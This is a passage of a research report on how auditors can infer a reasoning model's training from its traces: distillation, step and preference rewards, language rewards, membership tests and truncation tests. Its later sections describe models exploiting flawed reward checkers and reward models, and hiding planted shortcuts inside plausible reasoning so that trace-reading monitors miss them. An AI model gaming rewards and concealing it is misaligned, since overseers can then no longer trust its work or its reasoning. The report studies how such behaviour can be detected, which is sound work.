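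A prompt can change how a model revises its reasoning without any training. Zeng and colleagues put up to three of R1's traces into the prompts of DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. On MATH-500, the mix of calculation, checking and backtracking in these models' traces became steadily more like R1's as the number of examples grew, although their accuracy didn't consistently improve. The way they divided up problems showed no clear trend. Commercial services may add hidden instructions to users' prompts, so an auditor testing a model through one could mistake their effect for an effect of training.

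Comparing the trained model with its reference model removes most of these differences, but not the effects of any imitation training that took place between the two. Comparing DeepSeek-R1 with its base model, for example, would combine the effects of two stages of imitation and two of reinforcement learning.

### What a student inherits from its teacher

Distillation also raises the question of whether the student copies only its teacher's answers and phrasing or also how the teacher's traces are organised. Zeng and colleagues compared R1 with both Qwen2.5-14B and the version of Qwen2.5-14B that DeepSeek distilled from R1. They used two similarity measures, each with a maximum of 1. Tree similarity compares the shapes of the trees, and move similarity compares how often one kind of move follows another, such as backtracking after a check.

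| Similarity to R1 | Before distillation | After distillation | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, MATH-500 | 0.715 | 0.728 | 5% |
| Moves, MATH-500 | 0.771 | 0.878 | 47% |
| Tree, Game of 24 | 0.360 | 0.426 | 10% |
| Moves, Game of 24 | 0.873 | 0.905 | 25% |

The student model moved closer to its teacher on every measure, but it picked up the teacher's pattern of calculating, checking and backtracking much more than its way of dividing up a problem. This supports a more limited claim than the paper's conclusion that distilled models inherit their teachers' reasoning behaviour. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, probably understates the inheritance a little, since errors in extracting the trees would keep even a perfect copy below 1. The measures also don't capture what the steps contain or when they occur, so a model that checks everything at the end can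 score the same as one that checks as it goes.

Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, show how backtracking can pass completely to a student, though in a very simple setting. Their model has to find a target at the end of one of several branches. It isn't told which branch is right, so it often has to go to the end of one, come back and try another. Each branch has K links in a row, and each link consists of L parallel paths between the same two points.

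Suppose the model learns by imitating only the shortest routes to the target. It learns always to keep going forwards, but the examples never show backtracking, so its behaviour in a dead end stays as random as it was before training. With five parallel paths per link, it gets back across a link with probability 5/6. It then continues in the same direction with probability only 1/6, because each of the five paths back towards the dead end is as likely as the way out. Its chance of getting past one link is therefore about 14%. If it turns round, it runs all the way to the dead end again. With three links, an attempt to leave the branch succeeds about 0.3% of the time. The time needed to leave grows exponentially with the number of links.

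A model trained by reinforcement learning enters dead ends during training, so it can learn how to respond to them. Wei and Kim prove that it learns to back out immediately, and that the search time then grows only in proportion to the number of branches times their length. They also prove that a new model can learn to search as efficiently by imitating this model's traces, because those traces include the returns from dead ends.

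The reward in Wei and Kim's proof is 1 for reaching the target, minus a penalty for each step. Every attempt continues until it reaches the target and receives the 1, so rewards differ only because of the step penalty. In their model, efficient backtracking is therefore a sign of pressure to use fewer steps. Wei and Kim expect a limit on the number of steps to have the same effect as the penalty, but they don't prove it.

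A student that copied such traces perfectly would have the same signature, and no number of additional traces would show which of the two had been trained with the reward. A signature found in a distilled model may therefore reflect the teacher's reward. The teacher in the physics experiment belongs to the Qwen 3 family, whose smaller models Alibaba also trained by distillation, so some of the student's habits may come from the teacher's own teacher.

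In practice, distilled models copy their teachers imperfectly, which leaves differences an auditor could use. Zeng and colleagues compared the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 with QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model of the same size that they describe as trained by reinforcement learning. QwQ-32B explored and checked more, and more often kept working after it had found the right answer. They call the study an initial exploration, and because it compares only one model of each kind, it can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the training data or the developer. Still, it suggests that reward-trained and distilled models can differ measurably even when both write long traces full of revision.

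### Tracing sentences to a teacher

If an auditor suspects a particular teacher, provenance tracing is a more direct check than counting revisions. It means working out where individual sentences in a model's traces came from, and it extends the comparison of probabilities described earlier to a third model. For a given sentence in the student's trace, the auditor calculates its probability under the student, the student's reference model and the suspected teacher, given everything before it in the trace.

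The figures in this example are invented:

| Sentence | Reference model | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So x = 4." | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 2 |
| "Let me test this on a tiny case first." | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 60 |
| "We proceed by substitution." | 1 in 20 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 25 |
| "Both routes agree, so I can stop here." | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 40 |

The sentence "So x = 4" is uninformative because all three models assign high probability to it. The tiny case probably came from the teacher, and the remark about substitution was retained from the student's earlier training. The last sentence is common only in the student, so it could come from another teacher, an accident of training or a reward that the student itself received. Sentences of this kind are the most useful for inferring the student's own reward, because excluding those that are also common in the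 teacher removes much of what the student could have inherited. For example, if the remaining sentences mostly cut the reasoning short, a length penalty on the student becomes more likely.

The method can mistake one model for another's teacher if both imitated a third model, or if similar rewards pushed both towards the same sentences. Testing several candidate teachers would help rule out a shared teacher but not similar rewards. The auditor also needs probabilities from all three models, so if the teacher is closed, the only option may be to test the student for distillation data. In August 2026, researchers reported that recovered reasoning traces suggest some models were trained on the output of others.

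## Rewards for steps, preferences and readable reasoning

Rewards for correct answers and brevity put few constraints on a trace's wording. Other rewards depend on the text itself. A process reward scores the steps, a preference reward favours responses that judges like, and a readability reward might check that the trace keeps to one language. These rewards sometimes leave clearer patterns in the traces than a reward for correct answers does. But small changes in the scoring formula can reverse a pattern, and developers can produce many of the same patterns by choosing which traces a model imitates.

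### How step scores become a training signal

A process reward usually comes from a model that reads the problem and the trace so far and scores the latest step. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained such a model on PRM800K, a collection of solutions in which people had marked each step right or wrong. Such data is expensive. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports that PRM800K needed 800,000 labels to cover 12,000 problems.

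The developer then has to combine the step scores, and the formula determines whether the model gains by writing more steps. Take the clean and repaired attempts from the first section, and suppose the model splits every right step in two without changing the mathematics:

| Attempt | Step scores | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, split | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
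| Repaired | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Repaired, split | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 0 |

If the reward is the sum of the step scores, splitting steps raises the reward of any trace. If it is the average, splitting helps only when the trace contains a mistake, because the extra correct steps reduce the weight of the wrong one. If it is the minimum, splitting never helps and may hurt slightly, since a scoring model that makes random errors is more likely to give at least one low score to a longer trace.

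Subtracting a baseline can reverse the pressure on the number of steps. Suppose two solutions are correct, one written as a single step and the other as ten, and the developer divides each step's score by the number of steps so that both solutions total 1. The single step scores 1 and each of the ten scores 0.1. If the algorithm compares every step with the average over all eleven, which is 0.18, the single step is 0.82 above it and the ten steps together are 0.82 below. The model learns to write one step, even though the two solutions had equal totals before the subtraction.

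### What models did with step scores

Cheng and colleagues show the effect of summing step scores in a real training example with nine steps. The first three steps plan the solution, and the other six carry it out with some errors. The planning steps scored well, and adding up the scores from each step to the end gives them credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. All six solution steps get negative credit. The fourth step is among them despite its own score of 0.90, because the steps after it scored badly. Training therefore makes planning more likely and solving less likely.

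In experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned to plan without solving anything. Training with summed scores collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, from 39.5% before training.

Their own method, PURE, approximates the minimum by multiplying each step score r by a weight proportional to e^(−r/T), with T set to 0.1 in training, so the lowest score dominates the total. The trained model averaged 49.3%, about the same as the 48.3% they got by rewarding only right answers. But longer training failed here too. At about step 270, the model began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The step-scoring model scores each step without access to later ones, so it gave these harmless openings a high score even when no solution followed. Checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems prevented this and raised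 the average to 53.3%.

When the researchers tried a step-level baseline, the model wrote its whole solution as one step with an enormous number of tokens. This happened because the algorithm subtracted an average step score once for every step, as in the example above, so if two responses had equal totals, the one with more steps lost more.

Rahman and colleagues got opposite results from one base model and one step-scoring model by changing the formula. One of their rewards was

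r = 0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y

where k of the n steps are right and y is 1 if the step-scoring model accepts the whole solution. The number of steps rose throughout training. One problem took the model 19 steps at training step 80 and 39 at step 270, by which time it was spreading simple additions over several steps. When they instead divided the scores by the number of steps and compared them with an average over all steps, the model put entire solutions inside a single pair of step tags.

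Repetition is another common failure. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) reports that when models were trained with two ordinary kinds of step-scoring model, the reward climbed quickly while the outputs grew repetitive and less accurate. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model rewarded for the quality of its critiques ended up repeating the same criticism. Steps can also get longer instead of more numerous, because step-scoring models tend to favour wordy steps. *CoLD* (2025) tries to remove this bias.

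For an auditor, the number of tokens per marked step is probably more informative than the number of steps. A reward for right answers puts little pressure on where a model places its step boundaries, so trivial steps or a whole solution under one marker would suggest that the steps were scored during training. Repetition is weaker evidence. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, the answer checker approved long, repetitive responses that happened to reach the right answer, and these responses ruined the training within five updates.

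A released model is unlikely to show any of this in its extreme form, because a developer would notice the collapse and change the reward. DeepSeek avoided the risk by using no neural reward models for reasoning problems when it trained R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that models learned to exploit them in large-scale training. Training with a process reward also doesn't always change the steps. Rahman and colleagues' simplest method had the step-scoring model check every step but used only its final verdict as the reward, so the model being trained gained nothing by changing how it divided its work.

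### A comparison on 45 questions

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) directly compared process and outcome rewards. They trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with GRPO on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for traces more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They then examined traces for 45 test questions, 15 at each of three levels of difficulty.

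| Reward | Steps beyond the reference | Steps matching the reference | Logically valid traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 3.00 | 79% | 56% |
| Process only | 6.49 | 64% | 22% |
| Outcome only | 3.64 | 77% | 40% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 3.49 | 84% | 60% |

The abstract describes the process-trained traces as more valid and closer to the reference length, which is the reverse of these results.

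The gap between 6.49 and 3.64 is consistent with step inflation. Chance in the choice of questions could explain it only if the excess varied a lot from question to question. With a standard deviation of six steps (an assumption), the difference between two averages over 45 questions would have a standard error of about 1.3, less than half the observed gap of 2.85. The larger problem is that the researchers trained one model per reward, with one random seed. Testing the same models on thousands of questions wouldn't show whether a second training run would have produced the same gap.

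Other figures in the table also make the result hard to trust. If rewarding steps increases their number, a model trained on a 90% process reward should show most of the effect, but its traces were slightly shorter than those from outcome training. The process-only model also matched the reference less often than the untrained model did, although its reward measured those matches. No reference solution in GSM8K's test set has more than 11 steps, so a trace could exceed its reference by at most 5.5 steps before the penalty applied, yet the average excess was 6.49. Perhaps a few traces were extremely long, or the evaluation counted steps differently from the reward. The comparison is compatible with the failures in larger models but adds little evidence.

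### When the step markers disappear

In *ExpRL*, Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) give a good reason for caution about step markers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems it had failed in 64 attempts, using a copy of the model to judge how well each part of a trace advanced towards a reference solution. They split the traces at "###", a heading marker that the model already wrote between steps. Before training, about 98.3% of its responses contained at least one marker. After training with the process reward, a large fraction had one or none.

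This looks like the single-step solutions in the other experiments, but the reward was calculated differently. Each part's advantage was its score minus the previous part's score, except that the first part's advantage was its score minus the final part's. For example, scores of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 give advantages of −0.75, 0.25 and 0.5. The advantages add up to zero for any trace, so the formula doesn't directly reward using more or fewer parts.

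Xiang and colleagues mainly blame the token limit. Any response longer than 16,384 tokens received a reward of zero. Responses lengthened steadily during training, then shortened sharply once they started to hit the limit. The number of markers stayed much more varied in a run without this rule, but that run also used a different model, a version of Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode turned off, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the limit. The researchers call the interaction an open issue. An auditor who found a model with hardly any step markers could easily blame a step-level baseline when the cause was a length limit.

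With the process reward, the model also checked its work, corrected itself and backtracked more often, according to labels from Claude Sonnet 4. But several of these habits also became more common under self-distillation, in which the model imitated the predictions of a copy that could see the reference solution. So more frequent revision isn't enough to identify a process reward either.

### Preference rewards and longer answers

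The best-known sign of training on a preference reward is response length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets. To find out how much of the improvement in reward came from length, they grouped responses by length into 20-token bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band.

| Preference data | Tokens before | Tokens after | Reward gain not due to length |
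|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| RLCD (conversation) | 59 | 94 | 27% |

They then replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on how close a response was to a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three datasets, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for the learned reward. These models wrote no separate reasoning traces, so the result concerns only the length of answers.

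Newer reward models don't all favour length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether five reward models could pick the right solution to a GSM8K problem. An older model, based on DeBERTa, picked it 84% of the time when it was verbose and only 50% when it was concise, as the 2023 results would suggest. The four newer models did better when the right solution was concise. Among these, the gap was largest for an 8-billion-parameter model from AllenAI, which scored 81% with concise solutions and 56% with verbose ones.

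Language models that act as judges also differ in the length they prefer. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five judges preferred longer responses, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. When the shorter response had been cut off, all five usually chose the complete one. A preference reward could therefore lengthen or shorten a model's responses, depending on where the preferences came from. Grading by a list of criteria favours longer responses more consistently. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study in which 90.2% of the weight went to things a response should contain, and longer responses met more of those criteria.

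Formatting may be more informative. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists line breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers as features that reward models can favour regardless of quality. A program that checks a numerical answer ignores these features, so a rise in them during reinforcement learning would be some evidence of a preference reward. They might become more common when a developer corrects for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that reward models rely on several correlated features, and suppressing one redirects the training pressure to others.

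### When the judge reads only the answer

A preference reward may not score the trace at all. DeepSeek's helpfulness model for R1 scored only the final summary, to interfere with the reasoning as little as possible, while its safety model scored the whole response, including the trace. DeepSeek also chose the helpfulness model's 66,000 training pairs so that preferred and rejected responses had comparable lengths, which should have weakened the usual length signature.

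Rewarding the answer alone still affects the trace, since GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. The idealised formula from earlier in the report shows what kind of effect to expect. Let z be a trace, a the answer that follows it and r(a) a reward that depends only on the answer. Adding up the trained probabilities of all the answers that could follow z gives

π(z) = π_ref(z) × E[exp(r(a)/β) | z] / Z

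where E is the average over the answers that the reference model would write after z. So a trace gains probability only by leading to answers that the reward model likes. Suppose β is 1, a liked answer earns one point and other answers earn nothing. A trace that leads to a liked answer 80% of the time then gains about 1.4 times as much probability as one that does so 40% of the time. Two traces that lead to the same answers equally often gain equally, however different their style.

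This suggests a test for an auditor with both sets of weights. The auditor rewrites a trace with bold headings, or in a friendlier tone, and keeps the mathematics the same. If the reference model is equally likely to write each answer after either version, a reward on the answer alone should leave the log ratios of the two versions about equal. A clear difference would suggest that training had also rewarded the style of the trace. This wouldn't prove it, because the same network writes both the trace and the answer, and habits can spread from one to the other. Nobody appears to have tried this test on a model with a known preference reward.

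DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because training on them for longer had led the model to exploit the helpfulness reward model. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. The effect of so little preference training on R1's traces may be hard to distinguish from other influences.

### Rewards for keeping to one language

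The clearest documented rewards for readability are for keeping a trace in one language. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek rewarded only for right answers and correct format, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one trace. For R1, DeepSeek added the share of words in the target language to the reward. When it tested a 7-billion-parameter distilled model without this term, the traces mixed languages more and more as training went on. Adding the term kept the language consistent, with about the same mathematics scores and slightly lower coding scores.

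Mistral had a similar problem with English, Chinese and Russian. *Magistral* (2025) describes how the company translated a tenth of its English problems into six other languages and gave a bonus of 0.1 if a classifier labeled the problem, reasoning and answer as being in the same language. *Think Natively* (2025) is stricter and subtracts a full point unless the detector finds only the language of the question.

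These formulas should affect the traces differently. Under DeepSeek's formula, one foreign word in a thousand lowers the reward by only 0.001 points, though GRPO can magnify even that when every attempt at a problem is right. Foreign words should therefore become steadily rarer. Under an all-or-nothing rule, foreign words don't lower the reward until they trigger the detector, and then they lower it a lot, so a model can gain by writing just enough of the target language to pass.

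This seems to have happened with the model from *Think Natively*, which also received a reward from a stronger model for matching reasoning in another language. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) found that the model's supposed target-language traces often contained Chinese and English words. In one example, each line opens with a little Thai and continues in formulas and English fragments. The paper's explanation is that the model reasons better in English and Chinese, and adds enough of the target language to pass the detector.

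A trace that stays in one language is weaker evidence, although rewarding only right answers can strongly reduce language consistency. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment in which such a reward reduced a small model's language consistency to zero, and adding a language term to the reward restored it without reducing accuracy. If a model has had a lot of reinforcement learning and still reasons consistently in Greek or Thai, something probably kept it in that language, perhaps a reward or perhaps imitation.

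### What developers disclose, and what imitation explains

DeepSeek documented both causes for R1. Before any reinforcement learning on R1, it collected R1-Zero's traces, discarded those that were wrong, repetitive or in mixed languages, and had another model rewrite the rest in the language of the question. Later it built about 600,000 reasoning examples from an intermediate version of R1, leaving out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. For other tasks, it asked for short paragraphs, a conversational tone and no markdown in the reasoning. These choices explain tidy, unformatted paragraphs in R1's traces more simply than a preference reward does.

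Even the pronouns come partly from the examples. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek wrote its first set of examples in the first person because users found it more engaging. It warns that the resulting vividness comes from its own engineering and could lead users to trust the model too much.

Other developers of open-weight models have disclosed less about how they trained the traces. MiniMax reported in 2025 that it had trained the reasoning of its M1 model against a reward model. M1 learned to exploit the reward model's bias toward long responses, and MiniMax had to recalibrate the reward model repeatedly during training. Alibaba removed guesswork, incomprehensible text and reasoning that contradicted the answer from the first examples Qwen 3 was trained to imitate, but did not specify whether its later preference training scored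 the traces or only the answers. Nvidia's account of its Llama Nemotron models does not specify this either. A developer's silence on this point is therefore poor evidence that it did not shape the traces.

Checkpoints would help separate the two causes. If traces become consistent during an imitation stage and then drift during reinforcement learning, the consistency probably came from the examples, with no language reward in use. If traces stay consistent throughout a long run on problems in several languages, a language reward is more likely. In DeepSeek's test, the distilled model had learned from filtered traces and still drifted without the language reward, which supports this interpretation. In a finished model, though, a last round of imitation can restore consistency and hide the drift.

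Text that appears to exploit a flaw in a language detector, such as the Thai openings, is more specific evidence. A developer who filtered imitation data with the same detector would also let such traces through, but only if the source model had written them. If the source model rarely produced them and the trained model often does, a reward is the better explanation.

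## Tests that resample or cut short a model's traces

An auditor who can run the model can experiment on it as well as read its traces, for instance by asking the same question many times, or by cutting a trace short and making the model answer at once. Asking repeatedly can show which questions a developer used in training, because RLVR makes a model's answers to those questions more alike. Cutting traces short can show that a reward had a shortcut, because a model that has learned the shortcut can often earn the reward before it has done the reasoning. Neither experiment identifies the reward itself, and in the most realistic trial so far the resampling test did little better than guessing.

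### How training makes repeated answers alike

In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026), Zhang, Yue and colleagues trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and DAPO for 200 steps, or about six passes through the training problems. At several checkpoints they sampled 32 answers to each of 300 training problems. Under both algorithms, the answers to each problem steadily became more alike in wording, logic and meaning.

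The researchers then looked for three-word sequences that appeared in at least half of the answers to a problem. Some repeated the question, some were stock phrases such as "Let's denote the", and others were pieces of mathematics. The number of mathematical sequences grew fastest. For most problems, the answers settled into two to four groups, each with its own approach.

Answers to problems outside the training set converged too. Between steps 50 and 200, the number of shared mathematical sequences rose from 856 to 4,673 on training problems and from 840 to 3,476 on unseen ones. The increase on unseen problems was thus about 70% as large as the increase on training problems. An auditor testing whether a particular problem was in the training set has to detect the remaining difference.

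### Min-kNN Distance

A test of whether a developer used a given prompt in training is called a membership test. Zhang, Yue and colleagues built one, Min-kNN Distance, on this convergence. It has four steps:

1. Sample 32 answers to the prompt.
2. For each pair of answers, count the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other, and divide by the length of the longer answer.
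3. For each answer, keep only the distance to its nearest neighbour.
4. Average the k smallest of these distances. The researchers used k = 10.

A low score suggests that the prompt was in the training set. Here is the calculation for four invented answers to 17 × 6 − 20, counting edits in whole words and setting k to 3:

| Answer | To A | To B | To C | To D | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 17 times 6 is 102, then minus 20 is 82 | – | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
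| B: 17 times 6 is 102, so minus 20 is 82 | 0.1 | – | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| C: 17 times 6 makes 102, then minus 20 makes 82 | 0.2 | 0.3 | – | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| D: 10 sixes and 7 sixes make 102, which leaves 82 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | – | 0.9 |

Each answer has ten words, and A and B differ in one of them, so their distance is 0.1. The score is the average of the three smallest nearest-neighbour distances, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, which is 0.13. Averaging all four would have given 0.33. The test leaves out the largest distance because a trained model can still produce an unusual answer occasionally.

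A score of 0.13 means little by itself, because almost any model will answer a simple question in much the same way every time. The auditor also needs scores for comparable prompts that the developer didn't use. But the test requires only the text of the answers, not token probabilities or a reference model. The researchers cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, so for a model that reasons at length, they compared only the openings of its traces.

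### Eight models and a doubtful comparison

Researchers usually report the accuracy of such tests as an AUC, which is the chance that the test ranks a random training prompt above a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. Min-kNN Distance averaged 0.70 over eight models. The six older methods averaged between 0.42 and 0.60, and the best of them was perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model. The first four models below are public releases. The researchers trained the other four on two sets of logic puzzles, K&K and SAT.

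| Model | Min-kNN Distance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| SimpleRL-32B | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, K&K | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, K&K | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, SAT | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SAT | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, help explain why the older methods do badly. They trained Qwen2-7B with GRPO on 640 problems, then tested whether the probability of a problem's reference solution could distinguish 64 of those problems from 64 held-out ones. The AUC was 0.491 before training and 0.494 after it. For a copy of the model trained to imitate the reference solutions, the AUC reached 0.908 after two passes. GRPO made the reference solutions less probable, but by the same amount for trained and held-out problems,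 because the reward never depended on the solutions' text. Accuracy changed a little more selectively, rising from 14.1% to 17.0% on the trained problems and falling from 13.2% to 8.8% on the held-out ones.

This makes the perplexity column above look suspicious, because perplexity scored 0.72 on two of the public models even though RLVR should leave little for it to detect. This is probably because the trained and unseen problems differed in kind. For the public models, Zhang, Yue and colleagues took the trained problems from each model's own training data and the unseen ones from AIME, BeyondAIME, Omni-Math and MATH-500. Most of the unseen problems are competition problems, and many are probably harder than the training problems. A model's attempts at hard problems tend to vary more, so Min-kNN Distance could separate the two groups even if the model had trained on neither.

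In the puzzle experiments, which are better controlled, the test still averaged 0.68, compared with 0.53 for perplexity. But each experiment used only 100 test puzzles, so the lowest result, 0.57, could easily be due to chance.

Two further checks have the same weakness. In one, the researchers had GPT-4o paraphrase 300 of DAPO-Qwen-32B's training problems, and the AUC fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. They conclude that the signal doesn't depend on a prompt's exact wording. That may be true, but a paraphrased problem is as hard as the original, so the AUC would also hold steady if the signal came from a difference in difficulty.

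They also tried the test on OpenR1-Distill-7B, which learned by imitating traces. For the prompts used in distillation, the test got an AUC of 0.76 and perplexity got 0.70. The researchers suggest that the student partly inherited its teacher's convergence, but it could equally have become repetitive on those prompts by imitating answers to them. Either way, similar answers don't show that a prompt was used in reinforcement learning or which reward was used with it.

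Knowing the prompts could still help an auditor indirectly. If the training prompts were mathematics problems with numerical answers, the auditor could reasonably guess that the model was rewarded for right answers. Requests for advice would suggest a preference reward. But the developer could have added a length penalty in either case.

### Using the model from before training

An auditor who has the reference model can measure how much the answers to each prompt changed. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a version of this test, called DIBA, in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*. DIBA samples several answers to a prompt from both models, records how often each model succeeds, and measures how much the token probabilities have changed. A classifier trained on prompts with known membership combines these measurements into one score.

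Liu, Zhang and colleagues drew both trained and unseen problems from the same part of the MATH dataset, so difficulty shouldn't separate them. The AUC for telling the two apart was between 0.71 and 0.84 for four trained models. It was between 0.77 and 0.94 on problems the model solved only some of the time, but between 0.49 and 0.55 on problems it always solved both before and after training. The lower range is expected, since the reward has no effect on training when every attempt is right.

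These conditions favour the auditor because a full training run made 60 passes through the problems and the classifier learned from labelled examples of the same kind. Early in training, when the model did equally well on trained and unseen problems, DIBA performed close to chance.

### Detecting distillation data

Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Distillation Data From Reasoning Models*, developed a test for prompts used in distillation. They noticed that a distilled model writes with near certainty when it answers a question it has trained on, and hesitates more over other questions. The auditor gives the model a question, has it choose the most probable token each time, and scores the first 300 tokens:

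S = (1/E) Σ (1 − pᵢ)^0.6

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, and E is the number of tokens with pᵢ below 1. The exponent makes small gaps between pᵢ and 1 count for more. A low score suggests that the question was in the distillation data. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60 would score 0.27, and three with probabilities of 0.99 would score 0.06.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on three collections of traces, holding out a fifth of each collection for comparison. The highest of the nine AUCs was 0.918, for the 32-billion-parameter model trained on the S1 collection. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen questions, the test found 47% of the questions the model had trained on. There were at most 200 unseen questions, so this threshold allowed no more than two false alarms, which makes the 47% a rough estimate.

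On another collection, S1.1, the AUC was only 0.56 to 0.65, and the test found about 10% of the trained questions at the same false positive rate. Gemini wrote the traces in S1 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote those in S1.1, so the test's success may depend on the teacher model. None of the collections had more than 1,000 examples, and the models went through them five times. A large developer would typically use far more data and repeat it less.

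### What happens under realistic training

Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026), in *WildTrace*, tested membership methods on models trained at a scale closer to that of commercial models. Starting from the OLMo 3 base model and its later public checkpoints, they ran imitation training on 2.15 million examples, preference training on 260,000 pairs of responses, and reinforcement learning on 170,000 prompts. For each stage, they compared 250 trained examples with 250 held-out examples from the same data in each of four subjects. For reinforcement learning, they chose only prompts that had produced a nonzero advantage and so had affected the model.

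No method worked well. The best of twelve had an average AUC of 0.529, and Min-kNN Distance averaged 0.509. Min-kNN Distance did best on mathematics problems from the reinforcement learning stage, as one would expect, with an AUC of 0.571. But even this may not be real detection, because classifiers given only the wording of the questions, with no access to the model, scored about 0.55 on the same problems.

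WildTrace doesn't include the token-probability test for distillation data, but it includes a simpler related test based on the perplexity of the model's own answers. Zhang, Choi and colleagues had measured an AUC of 0.753 with that simpler test on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on S1. In WildTrace, its AUC was at most 0.521 on the model trained by imitation. The full test would probably do somewhat better, but it would need a much higher score to be useful.

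The amount of training data seems to be a large part of the problem. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the same trained examples and increased the rest of the training set from 10,000 examples towards 200,000. By 100,000, the best method performed close to chance.

WildTrace also shows how misleading a poor comparison can be. A perplexity test separated general questions from programming tasks with an AUC of 0.908, although the model had trained on neither group. For mathematics against programming, the AUC was 0.63. The earlier Min-kNN Distance results on public models compared mathematics with mathematics, so the distortion there is probably smaller, but with an AUC of 0.7, even a small distortion could matter.

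These results come from a single family of 7-billion-parameter models, so they aren't conclusive. Repeating a small set of prompts many times in reinforcement learning may leave clearer signs than WildTrace's recipe did. Still, an auditor learns very little from a negative result on any of these tests.

### Cutting a trace short

Truncation tests examine how much of its trace a model needs. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that exploiting a flaw in a reward is usually easier than solving the problem. A model that exploits the flaw may still write a long, sensible-looking trace, but it won't need most of that trace.

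Their test, TRACE, cuts a finished trace at successive percentages of its length, inserts the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, and has the model answer immediately. For mathematics problems, the researchers sampled five answers at each cut and recorded the share that earned the reward. The TRACE score is the area under the curve that plots this share against the percentage of the trace kept.

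Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the auditor cuts two traces at five points:

| Share of trace kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that solves the problem | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Model that uses a shortcut | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If straight lines join the points, the area for each quarter is the average height of its two endpoints times 0.25. The first model scores 0.25 × (0 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.7), or about 0.28, and the second scores 0.25 × (0.9 + 1 + 1 + 1), or about 0.98. Wang, Joshi and colleagues flag a score as high if it exceeds the average score of the model before reinforcement learning.

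### Planted shortcuts in mathematics and code

The researchers trained Qwen and Llama models in environments with deliberate flaws. In one math environment, the right answer appeared at the start of the question, disguised as a problem number. In another, the answer checker also accepted any negative number. For programming, they either put a solution in the prompt and told the model not to use it, or had the checker pass any program that contained the word "else".

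The models learned to hide these shortcuts without any reward for hiding them. One question, labelled "0.", asked for the most carrots a horse could earn by moving round a chessboard. The trained model calculated 2 carrots and claimed that a path earning them was possible, but then concluded that the answer was 0 because the horse would always pay more than it earned. In the environment with the faulty checker, another model calculated 22 but answered −22.

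For comparison, the researchers used a larger language model as a monitor, which read each full trace and judged whether it showed exploitation. They scored both methods with F1, which combines the share of exploiting responses found with the share of flags that were correct, and has a maximum of 1. TRACE scored more than 65% higher than a 72-billion-parameter monitor in mathematics, and more than 30% higher than a 32-billion-parameter monitor in code.

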